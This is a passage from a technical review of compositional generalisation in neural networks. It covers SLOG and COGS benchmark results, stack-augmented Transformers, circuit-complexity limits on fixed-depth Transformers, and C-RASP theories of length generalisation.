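|---|---|---|---|
| beside: `PP/NP` | car: `NP` | beside car: `NP\NP` | none |
| cat: `NP` | beside car: `NP\NP` | cat beside car: `NP` | the car modifies the cat |
| chased: `(S\NP)/NP` | cat beside car: `NP` | chased cat beside car: `S\NP` | the cat is the one chased |
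| dog: `NP` | chased cat beside car: `S\NP` | whole sentence: `S` | the dog is the chaser |

The relations in the last column make up the logical form. The system processes a tree from the bottom up, as a recursive network does, but uses written rules instead of a learned cell.

Only the tagger is trained. It takes its word vectors from BERT, a Transformer that Google trained on large amounts of text, and adds about 30,000 trainable parameters. Wei wrote the rest by hand: 26 tags and 37 rules for combining them, including the role each noun receives. Four of the tags are specifically for SLOG's relative clauses and questions, and two more resolve ambiguities about recipients. Another program derives the correct tags for the training sentences from their logical forms. Much of the knowledge SLOG is meant to test is therefore in the system before training starts.

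The table shows mean accuracy in per cent. The CCG system appears twice, once with BERT and once with DeBERTa, a later and larger model from Microsoft. The last column gives results for another of Wei's systems, based on a cellular automaton.

| New structure | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser | CCG, BERT | CCG, DeBERTa | Cellular automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, depth 3 | 93.1 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
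| Prepositional phrases, depth 5–12 | 16.6 | 20.6 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| "That" clauses, depth 3 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 18.8 | 81.9 | 100.0 |
| "That" clauses, depth 5–12 | 5.3 | 12.1 | 100.0 | 17.7 | 64.8 | 100.0 |
| Centre embedding, depth 3 | 64.1 | 50.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Centre embedding, depth 5–12 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 80.6 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Prepositional phrase on indirect object | 53.8 | 71.2 | 90.4 | 97.6 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
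| Prepositional phrase on subject | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 | 92.8 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Relative clause on indirect object | 36.6 | 55.0 | 74.4 | 78.4 | 95.7 | 100.0 |
| Relative clause on subject | 0.2 | 29.5 | 55.8 | 61.9 | 52.0 | 4.7 |
| "The cat that Emma gave a cake to" | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 96.9 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| "Who wanted to sleep?" | 98.1 | 93.3 | 99.8 | 77.8 | 91.9 | 99.2 |
| "Who was helped by Emma?" | 100.0 | 15.3 | 100.0 | 85.9 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
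| "What did Emma give to the cat?" | 98.5 | 8.6 | 29.4 | 96.3 | 99.6 | 0.0 |
| "Who did Noah give the cake to?" | 0.4 | 73.5 | 41.4 | 71.4 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| "What did the cat on a table see?" | 36.8 | 20.8 | 55.6 | 73.9 | 84.5 | 41.4 |
| "What did Emma say that the cat found?" | 24.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 48.4 | 84.7 | 0.0 |
| Overall | 40.6 | 40.1 | 70.8 | 75.9 | 90.7 | 67.3 |

AM-Parser is almost perfect on nesting but fails completely on two other structures. Li and colleagues traced one failure to the version of the parser they used, which can't produce trees with crossing links. In "What did Emma say that the cat found?", the link from "found" to "what" has to cross another link. A version that allows crossings got 36% of these questions right but did worse on most other structures. The other failure, on "the cat that Emma gave a cake to", comes from tags that are rare in the training data.

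With BERT, Wei's CCG system did better than AM-Parser on all five structures that move a modifier or change which noun a relative clause is missing, but worse on all six tests of nesting. Wei takes this pattern as evidence that tags should encode direction (left or right), since word order matters more for the first group. The average gain in the first group is 29.9 points, but it falls to about 13 without the one structure on which AM-Parser scored zero. The two systems also differ in how they train and decode, as Wei acknowledges, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of encoding direction.

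The 90.7% depends on a favourable choice of language model. Wei tried nine, and the other eight gave overall scores between 69.8% and 79.9%. For two of the models, the larger version did worse than the smaller one. Results also varied widely between runs on nested "that" clauses, even with DeBERTa. The grammar's rules can handle any depth, but one wrong tag in a long sentence can still make the result wrong.

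### Learning the combination rules

The cellular automaton comes from *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026). It starts with BERT's vectors but reduces each to one of 32 codes, which removes most of the information BERT has added to it about the rest of the sentence. A small network then updates each position using its own state and those of its two neighbours. It repeats the same update up to 60 times, so information can travel along the sentence. At the end, the word that heads the sentence should have the tag S, and every other position should be marked as absorbed.

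This network learns its own update rule, but people wrote the grammar used to produce its training data. Wei used 24 hand-made tags and a conventional parser to work out the correct starting tags and final state for each training sentence. The same grammar converts the tags into a logical form. The title's claim therefore applies only to the part of the system that combines words.

The learned rule handled every sentence with deeper nesting, including centre embedding down to depth 12. On other structures, it often got all examples of a sentence pattern right or all of them wrong. For example, it scored 41.4% on questions with modified nouns because it got every example of six patterns right and every example of the other four wrong. The six patterns ask about the subject, as in "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", and the other four ask about an object of an active verb.

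Wei says the object failures occur because the training data contain no questions, but Li and colleagues describe training sentences that include simple object questions like "What did Emma see?" Wei's explanation for modified subjects is more convincing. In training, modifiers appear only to the right of the main verb, and the automaton failed whenever one appeared to the verb's left. It could repeat a known combination to any tested depth, but it didn't extend it to the other side of the verb.

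### How much of the failure comes from the test

Wu and colleagues showed that low scores on COGS come partly from its notation, so they don't always mean that a model has misunderstood the sentence. Every variable in a COGS formula begins with the symbols "x" and "_", which carry no information. Deleting them raised a Transformer's accuracy on one lexical type from 74.4% to 91.9%. In the original notation, a comma comes before "x" 44,846 times in the training data but before "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times. This may have made the model too likely to write an "x" where a name belonged.

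The notation also affects results on the structural types. Since the variables are numbered by word position, long test sentences need numbers the model has never seen in training. Wu and colleagues joined training examples to make longer ones, without adding deeper nesting. Accuracy on nested phrases and clauses then rose above the best published results. They conclude that the near-total failure on these types was largely a failure to handle length.

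The failure on modified subjects was harder to fix. In training, modifiers attach only to objects, which come late in the sentence, so modifiers always have high variable numbers. Wu and colleagues moved some objects to the front and inserted "um" in some sentences so that modifiers would also occur with low numbers. This raised the Transformer's accuracy on modified subjects from 0% to 20.5%. Accuracy reached 82.7% when they added sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" and gave "painting the spaceship" the same label as a prepositional phrase. But these sentences contain modified subjects, so the test no longer requires an entirely new structure.

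ReCOGS, a revised version of the COGS benchmark, includes longer training examples and replaces position-based variable numbers with random ones. On sentences with modified subjects, a Transformer got only 4.5% right and an LSTM got 13.4%.

For SLOG, Li and colleagues also tried a notation without variables. T5's overall score rose from 40.6% to 72.7% and LLaMA's from 40.1% to 71.3%. But the simpler notation leaves out part of the meaning. Wu and colleagues point out that its formula for "A zebra needs to walk" could equally mean that one zebra needs another zebra to walk. Deep centre embedding also remained very hard, with T5 scoring 7.8% and LLaMA 9.4%.

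Wu and colleagues also question whether the test of modified subjects is fair. A learner who has seen prepositional phrases only after objects might reasonably conclude that they can't follow subjects, because real languages have such restrictions. In *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026) worked out, without training a model, which distinctions a learner has to ignore before the COGS test sentences fit patterns in the training data. If the learner keeps all distinctions, only 2.5% of the sentences with modified subjects fit. If it treats the roles of doer, recipient and thing affected as interchangeable, 92% do. The right answer therefore depends on an assumption that the training data don't supply.

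SLOG partly answers this objection. Its training data include 100 standalone phrases such as "the cat on the table", which show that a modified noun doesn't have to be an object. The Transformer trained from scratch still scored 0.0% on modified subjects.

A Transformer could in principle do much better. In *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, Bruns (2025) hand-wrote a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a Transformer. The program works on a version of ReCOGS that keeps the position-based numbers. It compares the sentence with 19 flat patterns, such as a noun followed by a verb and another noun. To find the subject and objects, it skips any noun that follows a preposition. It writes the formula one token at a time, which lets it handle nested phrases and clauses without building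 a tree.

The program got every example right in all types except modified subjects, where it scored 92.2%, while Transformers that learned the same task from data averaged 19.7%. So the architecture can represent a good solution, within limits of length and depth, but training doesn't produce it. Bruns's result also means that a high score on COGS isn't evidence of tree-like processing. The result is less informative about SLOG, which includes centre embedding, a structure absent from COGS in which skipping a phrase isn't enough to pair each verb with its noun.

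Without the rule for skipping nouns after prepositions, the program would sometimes choose the nearest noun instead of the right one, for example by making the mat the subject of "A cat on the mat froze". Bruns used this mistake to predict a particular class of errors in trained Transformers, and 96% of the predictions were correct.

Bruns cites experiments by Petty and colleagues (2024) in which Transformers with up to 32 layers stayed near 0% on the structural types of COGS. Together with the hand-written program, this makes a lack of layers an unlikely explanation for the trained models' failure on modified subjects, which require little depth.

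### Questions and the choice between two rules

Linguists have long used English questions to study a similar choice between word order and structure. To turn "My walrus does move" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. A learner could infer that the rule is "move the first auxiliary verb" or "move the auxiliary of the main clause". The two rules give different results for "My raven that doesn't sleep does change". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my raven that doesn't sleep change?", while moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my raven that sleep does change?".

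Children follow the structural rule, and Noam Chomsky argued that they must be born with a preference for it because they hardly ever hear sentences that would distinguish the two rules. Others dispute how rare such sentences are. Experimenters can exclude them from a neural network's training data. In the usual set-up, 100,000 training examples fit both rules, and 10,000 test examples fit only the structural one. The training data include statements with relative clauses before the main verb, but the model only has to copy these.

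DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, report that standard networks in earlier studies mostly failed to follow the structural rule unless they received information about syntax or were first trained on very large amounts of text. Transformers also often moved towards the structural rule if they continued to train well after they had mastered sentences like those in training. In one such experiment, by Ahuja and colleagues (2025), a Transformer began about 76% of the test questions with the right verb.

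DuSell and Cotterell produced a preference for structure without these conditions by adding a stack to the network. A stack is a form of memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out. Parsers use stacks to return to an unfinished phrase after dealing with another one inside it. Here, the network could set aside "my raven" while it processes "that doesn't sleep". It has to learn when to store and retrieve items from the task alone.

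To make this trainable, the network weights the possible actions and reads a mixture of their results. The simpler design uses three actions: store, remove and do nothing. The nondeterministic stack tracks all possible sequences of a larger set of actions, so it can represent several analyses of a sentence at once. DuSell and Cotterell replaced attention with a stack in one or two of a Transformer's five layers and kept every model at about 200,000 parameters. The table gives averages over five runs on the test questions.

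| Transformer | Whole question right | First verb right |
|---|---|---|
| No stack | 0.5% | 64.5% |
| One simple stack | 3.9% | 32.5% |
| Two simple stacks | 16.1% | 69.7% |
| One nondeterministic stack | 31.8% | 73.2% |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 19.1% | 86.2% |

The column for the first verb is the weaker evidence, because a network can score well above zero there without following the rule. LSTMs that had barely learned the training task also began about half the questions with the right verb. Getting the whole question right is a better test, and the nondeterministic stack made a large difference on it. But its result had a standard deviation of 19 points between runs, and even the best design got fewer than a third of the questions entirely right. By contrast, simple recurrent networks preferred the linear rule with or without a stack.

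The advantage disappeared in a second task, changing sentences from past to present tense. In "Our zebra below the vultures changed", the verb should agree with "zebra" and become "changes". A model that follows word order makes it agree with the nearest noun, "vultures", and writes "change". The ordinary Transformer got 7.9% of these sentences right and the best stack version 8.6%. All the models preferred agreement with the nearest noun. Earlier researchers have suggested that the task is unnatural, since English speakers don't form the present tense from the past. Still, a stack should make it easier to find the subject across an intervening phrase, and it hardly helped here.

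## Does a fixed number of layers explain the failure?

A common explanation for the failures on nested expressions is that a Transformer has too few layers. The argument has three premises:

1. Evaluating an expression of depth *d* takes *d* steps, one after another, because each outer operation needs the results of the inner ones.
2. One layer can perform only a limited number of these steps.
3. A Transformer has the same number of layers for every input.

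If a model has L layers and each resolves at most *k* levels of nesting, the model will fail on some expressions with more than *k* × L levels. Zhiyuan He, in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, assumes that *k* is 1, so a six-layer model could handle at most six levels.

The argument is about what the network can compute, whatever its weights. If it explains the failures, training on deeper expressions shouldn't remove them, but adding layers should help.

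### Order, waiting and the number of steps

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea list three abilities that a network probably needs for tasks like ListOps, similar to an earlier list by Csordás and colleagues.

The innermost operation can be anywhere in the input, so the network has to be able to work in any order. Csordás and colleagues add that every operation has to be available at every step. In a standard Transformer each layer has its own weights, so a layer that has learned to compute MIN can't help with a MIN that has to be computed in a later layer. Csordás and colleagues therefore use the same weights in every layer.

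The network also has to leave some vectors unchanged. In MAX(1, 3, SUM(4, 5, MIN(9, 7)), 4), the vectors for 1, 3 and the final 4 have to stay the same while the network evaluates the inner lists. A standard layer always transforms every vector. A gate makes it easier to preserve a vector, because it uses learned numbers between 0 and 1 to set how much of the old vector to keep.

Finally, the number of steps should adapt to the input and have no upper limit. But Csordás and colleagues require only that the network has enough layers for the deepest expression it will process.

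The fixed-layer argument is only about the number of steps. A network could have plenty of layers and still fail because it can't keep the outer values intact, or because its later layers never learned the required operation.

### Evaluating a deep expression in fewer steps

The first premise is false as stated. A network can start on the outer operations before it has the inner result, by working out what they would do with each possible result.

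Take the expression `11*0+-1+1*-0+1*` in He's postfix notation, where `*` is AND, `+` is OR and `-` is NOT. It starts with 1 and applies eight operations in a chain: AND 1, OR 0, NOT, OR 1, AND 1, NOT, OR 0, AND 1. Each one does something simple to the value it receives. AND 1 and OR 0 keep it, NOT flips it, and OR 1 always gives 1. Two neighbouring operations combine into another function of the same kind, even if their input is still unknown. For example, a flip followed by "always 1" is "always 1". Combining neighbours in pairs halves the chain each round:

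| Round | Functions, from the innermost outwards |
|---|---|
| Start | keep, keep, flip, always 1, keep, flip, keep, keep |
| 1 | keep, always 1, flip, keep |
| 2 | always 1, flip |
| 3 | always 0 |

Reaching the answer, 0, takes three rounds instead of eight steps. As with a balanced tree, doubling the length of the chain adds only one round.

For expressions that branch, the network picks a subexpression that contains between a third and two thirds of the whole and evaluates it. At the same time, it evaluates the rest twice, once as if the subexpression were 0 and once as if it were 1, and then keeps the version that matches the subexpression's actual value. It can split each part again in the same way, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the expression's length. This method takes extra computation because the network also evaluates versions that it discards. ListOps requires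 ten versions instead of two, one for each digit.

The saving is greatest for expressions that are deep for their length. A fully branching expression with two arguments per operator and ten levels has 1,023 operators. The base-2 logarithm of 1,023 is about ten, the same as the number of levels, so there is little to save. Still, depth alone doesn't determine how many steps a network needs, because that number depends on the logarithm of the length.

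### What one layer does in a trained model

Zhiyuan He examined how much each layer contributes by taking a six-layer model trained on Boolean expressions and applying its output layer to the last token's vector after every layer. This shows the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. The correct answer is 1 for all five expressions, so a score near 1 means the output is already close to correct.

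| Expression | Depth | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `101*+` | 2 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| `110*1*+` | 3 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| `10-0*1*+` | 4 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| `110*-0*1*+` | 5 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| `11+10*-0*1*+` | 5 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

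He concludes that the model resolves deeper operations in later layers. The last two expressions have the same depth but different numbers of operators, and their scores are almost the same. He takes this as a sign that the model handles the additional operator in parallel.

The scores are weak evidence that each level takes a layer. Only the shallowest expression scores high before layer 5. The scores for depths 3, 4 and 5 all jump at layer 5, but they would jump at different layers if each level took one. The examples are also poorly chosen. `101*+` means 1 OR (0 AND 1), and in all five expressions the outermost operation is likewise an OR whose first argument is 1, so the answer is 1 regardless of the second argument. The model still has to match the first digit to the last operator, which may be harder in a deeper expression, but it doesn't have to evaluate anything in between.

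Csordás and colleagues provide better evidence from a task with chains of functions. Each function is a table that turns any of eight symbols into another. Given an input such as `101 d a b`, the model should apply *d* to the symbol 101, then *a*, then *b*. They trained their modified Transformer, which has gates and shares its weights across layers, on chains of up to five functions. They tested it on chains of nine or ten, written either in the order of application or in reverse.

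| Layers | Accuracy, order of application | Accuracy, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 100% | 99% |
| 10 | 75% | 62% |
| 8 | 23% | 24% |
| 6 | 22% | 15% |
| 4 | 14% | 13% |

Guessing would score 12.5%. Csordás and colleagues had predicted that ten functions would need about 12 layers, one for each function and a couple to read the input and write the answer, and the result fits this well. All the models with six or more layers got at least 96% on chains of the training length, so a model can do well on those chains and still have too few layers for longer ones.

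Yet combining neighbours in pairs would solve a chain of functions in four rounds. To do this, the network would have to represent whole functions instead of single symbols, and each function is one of 40,320 ways to match eight symbols with eight. The trained models evidently went through the chain one function at a time. Csordás and colleagues argue that this is preferable, because a layer that merges several operations is faster but more specialised, and so harder to reuse in new combinations. The number of layers therefore limited the procedure that these models had learned, but a different procedure might still fit within the same number of layers.

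Other trained models don't process exactly one level per layer. On ListOps, the modified Transformer seems to take two layers for each operation, one to connect the arguments to their operator and one to write the result. At that rate, a standard Transformer with six layers could finish only three levels, but it got 98% of expressions with up to five levels right, and 74% of those with seven or eight.

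### What any fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for every input length requires a family of circuits, one for each length.

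TC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, however long the input is. The number of gates can grow no faster than some power of the input length. Each gate can take any number of inputs and can count them, for example by returning 1 if more than half are 1. In NC¹, gates take at most two inputs, but the depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, because a tree of two-input gates can do the counting.

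William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Attention adds up values from many tokens, which counting gates can do in a fixed number of steps, so a circuit of fixed depth can compute a fixed number of layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) extends the result to Transformers whose vector width grows with the input length, but no faster than some power of it.

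Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that evaluating Boolean formulas is complete for NC¹, meaning that it is in NC¹ and every other problem in NC¹ reduces to it by a simple translation. If formula evaluation were in TC⁰, the two classes would be the same. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no Transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate Boolean formulas of every length. The same limit applies to ListOps, because it can express any Boolean formula. Let 0 stand for false and 5 for true. Then MIN is AND, MAX is OR, and SUM(5, x) is NOT, since 5 + 5 gives 0 modulo 10.

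This conclusion assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which most researchers believe but nobody had proved by June 2026, when *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) described the lack of strong lower bounds for TC⁰ as a central open problem. Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, is a lower bound for circuits that add and multiply, and doesn't settle this question. If TC⁰ and NC¹ were equal, the theoretical case against a fixed number of layers would no longer hold for these tasks. Transformers still might not be able to evaluate every formula, because TC⁰ is only an upper limit on what they can do.

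Michael Hahn proved a limit in 2020 that needs no such assumption, but it applies to a weaker kind of network, in which each attention head takes its value from a single token instead of a weighted mixture. With a fixed number of layers and heads, such a network can't determine for every length whether a string has an even number of 1s, or whether a string with two kinds of brackets is correctly nested. For the usual softmax attention, Hahn proved only that, under certain conditions, changing one token of a long input hardly changes the output, so the network can't become confident about whether the number of 1s is even.

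Counting 1s doesn't involve nesting, and the same problem occurs in flat ListOps expressions. SUM applied to a list of 0s and 5s returns 5 if the number of 5s is odd and 0 if it is even. So a network of the kind Hahn studied will fail on a single SUM if the list is long enough. This is a limit on the number of arguments, so it isn't evidence about depth.

### What extra layers add

Merrill and Sabharwal also asked what happens if the number of layers grows very slowly with the input, in proportion to the logarithm of its length. They proved that a Transformer can then recognise any regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can check from left to right. For strings of length *n*, their construction uses

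4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 29 layers for 64 tokens and 77 for 262,144, so doubling the length costs only four layers. This construction doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. The claim that some regular languages are out of reach for every fixed number of layers does, and it depends on the same one, that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

The proof relies on combining neighbours in pairs, as in the chain of Boolean operations above. Each token acts as a function from one state to the next, and two neighbouring functions combine into a third. The theorem covers such chains because they form a regular language, with the value so far as part of the state. It doesn't cover branching formulas, and Merrill and Sabharwal leave the depth these require to future work. They do show that logarithmic depth is enough to determine whether a path connects two points in a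 graph. The network first finds all paths of one step, then repeatedly doubles the maximum path length.

To compare the theory with trained models, they used a task in which each token reorders five objects and the model has to give the combined reordering after every token. They trained Transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. For each model, they recorded the last position at which it was at least 95% accurate, and they kept the best of several runs for each size. The results fit the line

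layers = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8

quite closely (r² = 0.93). This corresponds to about 23 tokens for 6 layers and 310 for 24. Making the vectors wider helped much less. In six-layer models, doubling the width added only about seven tokens.

The number of layers does seem to have limited the models here. Their training data included sequences far longer than they could handle, so a shortage of long examples can't explain why they failed.

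### Failures with layers to spare

Most of the failures on ListOps and logical formulas occur just beyond the training data, and the evidence suggests that the fixed number of layers doesn't cause these. On logical inference, for example, the Transformer that Tran and colleagues tested kept up with the LSTM when training covered all lengths. If it had too few layers for the task, it would have fallen behind in that test too.

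He's eight-layer model did about as well as the four-layer one. If each layer resolved one level, the eight-layer model should have handled four more levels.

Csordás and colleagues tested Transformers whose layers all shared the same weights, so every operation was available at every step. An 11-layer model learned arithmetic expressions with up to five levels almost perfectly. It got only 47% right on expressions with seven or eight levels, although 11 layers should have been enough at one layer per operation. On chains of nine or ten functions, an 11-layer model scored at chance, with 13% when the functions were listed in the order they are applied and 12% when they were listed in reverse. The modified version did far better with ten layers, while the unmodified one stayed at chance even when allowed up to 14 steps.

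Csordás and colleagues tried using more layers in these unmodified models, but without a mechanism for stopping early, they couldn't train them to do well even on chains of familiar length. So adding layers can make a network harder to train, and even if a theorem shows that some set of weights could compute the answer, training may not find those weights.

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea tried the most direct remedy, running more layers, on the modified Transformer. They had trained it with 20 layers, but because the layers share weights, they could repeat them more often in testing. Some of their longer ListOps expressions have up to 20 levels. At two layers per operation, these need at least 40 layers, so 24 should be too few and 48 enough. But going from 24 to 48 lowered accuracy from 33.25% to 28.6% on expressions of 200 to 300 tokens, and from 95.1% to 91.25% on expressions with eight to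 ten levels. Accuracy rose only on the test sets that allow more arguments per operator. The model had never run for 48 steps in training, which may have lowered its accuracy, but a shortage of layers clearly wasn't its only problem.

Some inputs that defeat Transformers hardly need any depth, such as `((id))` in Wei's experiment and the COGS sentences with modified subjects.

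## Which rule does training pick? Shortcuts, positions and guarantees

A Transformer may have enough layers to compute the right rule and still learn a different one. If no training input is longer than 50 tokens, a rule that goes wrong at token 51 fits the data as well as the correct rule. The shortcut for adding 1 to binary numbers fitted almost all of that model's training examples. Several groups have tried to predict which tasks lead to such shortcuts. Most of this work is about length generalisation, but it also has consequences for nesting.

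### The RASP-L conjecture

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced RASP-L, a version of RASP (the language of Bruns's program for COGS) that restricts how programs can use positions. The paper conjectures that Transformers tend to length-generalise on tasks that a short RASP-L program can solve, and tend not to on other tasks.

Copying shows why positions matter. Suppose a model has to repeat the sequence *k d m p*. After writing *d*, it can find *d* in the input and write the token after it, *m*. This works at any length if no token occurs twice. In *k d m d p*, *d* is followed first by *m* and then by *p*, so the model also has to track its position. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists copying without repeated tokens among the tasks that have a RASP-L program, along with counting, sorting and finding the most common token. General copying, addition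 and parity, which asks whether the number of 1s in a string is even, had no known program.

The conjecture had experimental support but no proof. RASP-L also lacked a complete formal definition, so it was hard to show that a task had no RASP-L program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) adds the more basic objection that training may not find a short program even if one exists, because a large network starts out mixing many computations together.

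### Programs that count

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. They used C-RASP, a simpler language in which each position holds numbers and true-or-false values. A program can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far meet a condition. It can then add, subtract and compare the counts.

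The following program, adapted from a formula in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025), checks whether a string of round brackets is correctly nested:

```
opened(i) = number of "(" up to position i
closed(i) = number of ")" up to position i
early(i)  = closed(i) > opened(i)
errors(i) = number of positions up to i where early is true
accept if, at the last position, opened = closed and errors = 0
```

The string `())()(` has three brackets of each kind, but the program rejects it because some closing brackets come too early:

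| | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| closed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| early | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| errors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The same five lines work for any length and any depth. Attention can do this kind of counting. If a head gives equal weight to every token so far, it outputs the proportion that meet a condition. Comparing two such proportions at the same position is equivalent to comparing the counts.

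Huang and colleagues also let programs use positions in two limited ways. A program can read tokens a fixed distance away, such as the previous one, and it can use a repeating pattern of positions, such as every second one.

### What the theorem guarantees

A Transformer with a learned vector for each position can only handle as many positions as it has vectors, so no single model of this kind can represent a rule for inputs of every length. Huang and colleagues therefore define the limit Transformer, a mathematical device that nobody trains. It has a fixed number of layers and a fixed width, but accepts inputs of any length. Its position vectors repeat at a fixed interval, and any other effect of position on attention depends only on the distance between two tokens and disappears beyond a fixed distance. Every C-RASP program of the kind just described has a matching limit Transformer.

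The theorem concerns a learner that works as follows:

1. It considers Transformers that accept inputs of up to *n* tokens.
2. It keeps those that give the right output for every possible input of up to *n*/2 tokens.
3. From these it picks one that is as simple as possible, or very nearly. The measure of complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the size and precision of the weights, and how much position alone makes distant tokens attend to one another.

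If a limit Transformer can perform the task, then for every *n* above some threshold, the Transformer this learner chooses is right on all inputs of up to *n* tokens, twice the training length. This is because only finitely many algorithms are below a given level of complexity. Each wrong one makes a mistake on some input, and the learner rejects it once the training data include inputs of that length.

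Real training differs from this because it uses a sample of inputs and gradient descent doesn't search for the simplest network that fits them. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the training inputs have to be, or that ordinary training must fail on tasks outside the class.

### A task outside the class

The class includes bracket checking but not a task that looks easier, deciding whether the last letter other than *e* in a string of *a*s, *b*s and *e*s is a *b*. The answer is yes for *abee* and no for *baee*. Both have one *a* and one *b*, so letter totals can't distinguish them. A program could record the number of *a*s before each *b*, but it can't compare that earlier count with the current one. Looking back a fixed distance doesn't help either, because any number of *e*s can follow the last *a* or *b*.

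A Transformer can express the right rule for any given length, for example by using positions to attend most strongly to the latest *a* or *b*. But this use of position has to work across ever longer distances, which a limit Transformer doesn't allow.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, training on inputs of up to 50 tokens and testing on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Of these languages, Transformers generalised to the longer inputs only on the 13 with programs, while LSTMs in earlier work had done well on nearly all 17. The researchers chose the training settings partly by accuracy on inputs of up to 100 tokens, so the successes show that Transformers can generalise with suitable settings, but not that every training run will.

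A small difference between two languages can determine whether transformers generalise to longer strings. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) found a procedure that decides whether any regular language has a C-RASP program. They compared strings built from the blocks *ab* and *bbaa* with strings built from *ab* and *aabb*, and transformers generalised well only on the first language. A program for that language can track the surplus of *b*s over *a*s. Every block that takes the surplus to one must also take it to two, so the program can check that these two events occur equally often. In the second language, a block can take the surplus of *a*s over *b*s to one without taking it to two, so the two counts don't have to match and an error can go unnoticed.

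### What this means for nested expressions

In this theory, checking nested brackets is a different problem from evaluating what is inside them. A chain of Boolean operations in He's postfix notation, for example, starts from 0. The operation `1+` (OR 1) sets the value to 1, `0*` (AND 0) sets it to 0, and `1*` (AND 1) leaves it unchanged. The final value is 1 only if the last operation to set it was `1+`. This is the "last *b*" task with different symbols, so no C-RASP program can evaluate such chains at every depth. Adding layers doesn't change this, because a limit Transformer can have any fixed number of them.

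However, the same chain is in the class if it is written with the outer operation first, as in OR(1, AND(0, …)). The first operation that sets the value then decides the answer, and a program can find that operation by counting.

ListOps also puts its operators first, but it is outside the class for another reason. Even a flat SUM can amount to parity, and Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program computes parity.

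By contrast, Wei's task of recognising legal arithmetic expressions is in the class, because it needs only a bracket count and a comparison of neighbouring tokens. Yet Wei's Transformer rejected `((id))`. The guarantee doesn't apply because it assumes training on every input up to a certain length, and Wei's first training set contained few nested brackets.

### Where the theory fails

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what Transformers can do, including C-RASP, and found that none explains all the results. The theories were much better at identifying hard tasks than easy ones. A task often counts as easy because someone has constructed suitable weights by hand, but training may not find them.

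C-RASP can also overestimate a task's difficulty. It classifies k-hop induction, a retrieval task, as hard, but Altabaa and colleagues trained small Transformers that length-generalised on it. C-RASP describes attention as counting and leaves out a head's ability to choose tokens by comparing queries with keys.

The parity results suggest that the Transformers failed for some reason other than learning a shortcut. They couldn't fit even the training data, so they hadn't learned a rule that worked only at short lengths. A theory that correctly predicts failure on parity can therefore still be wrong about the cause.

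### How long the training examples need to be

Huang and colleagues proved that some sufficient training length exists. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no algorithm can calculate one from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs that nest counting only two levels deep. With such a bound, one could test whether two programs are equivalent by running both on every string up to that length. But C-RASP programs can encode equations whose solutions must be whole numbers, so this test would determine whether a given equation has a solution, which mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do for all such equations.

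The result is about the worst case, and many tasks may need only short examples. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues also found a computable bound on the training length that guarantees success for a restricted form of C-RASP, which allows only positive coefficients. This form can check whether a string has at least five *a*s, but not whether it has more *a*s than *b*s. It is as powerful as a Transformer with fixed numerical precision. The bound grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case training does need a string that long.

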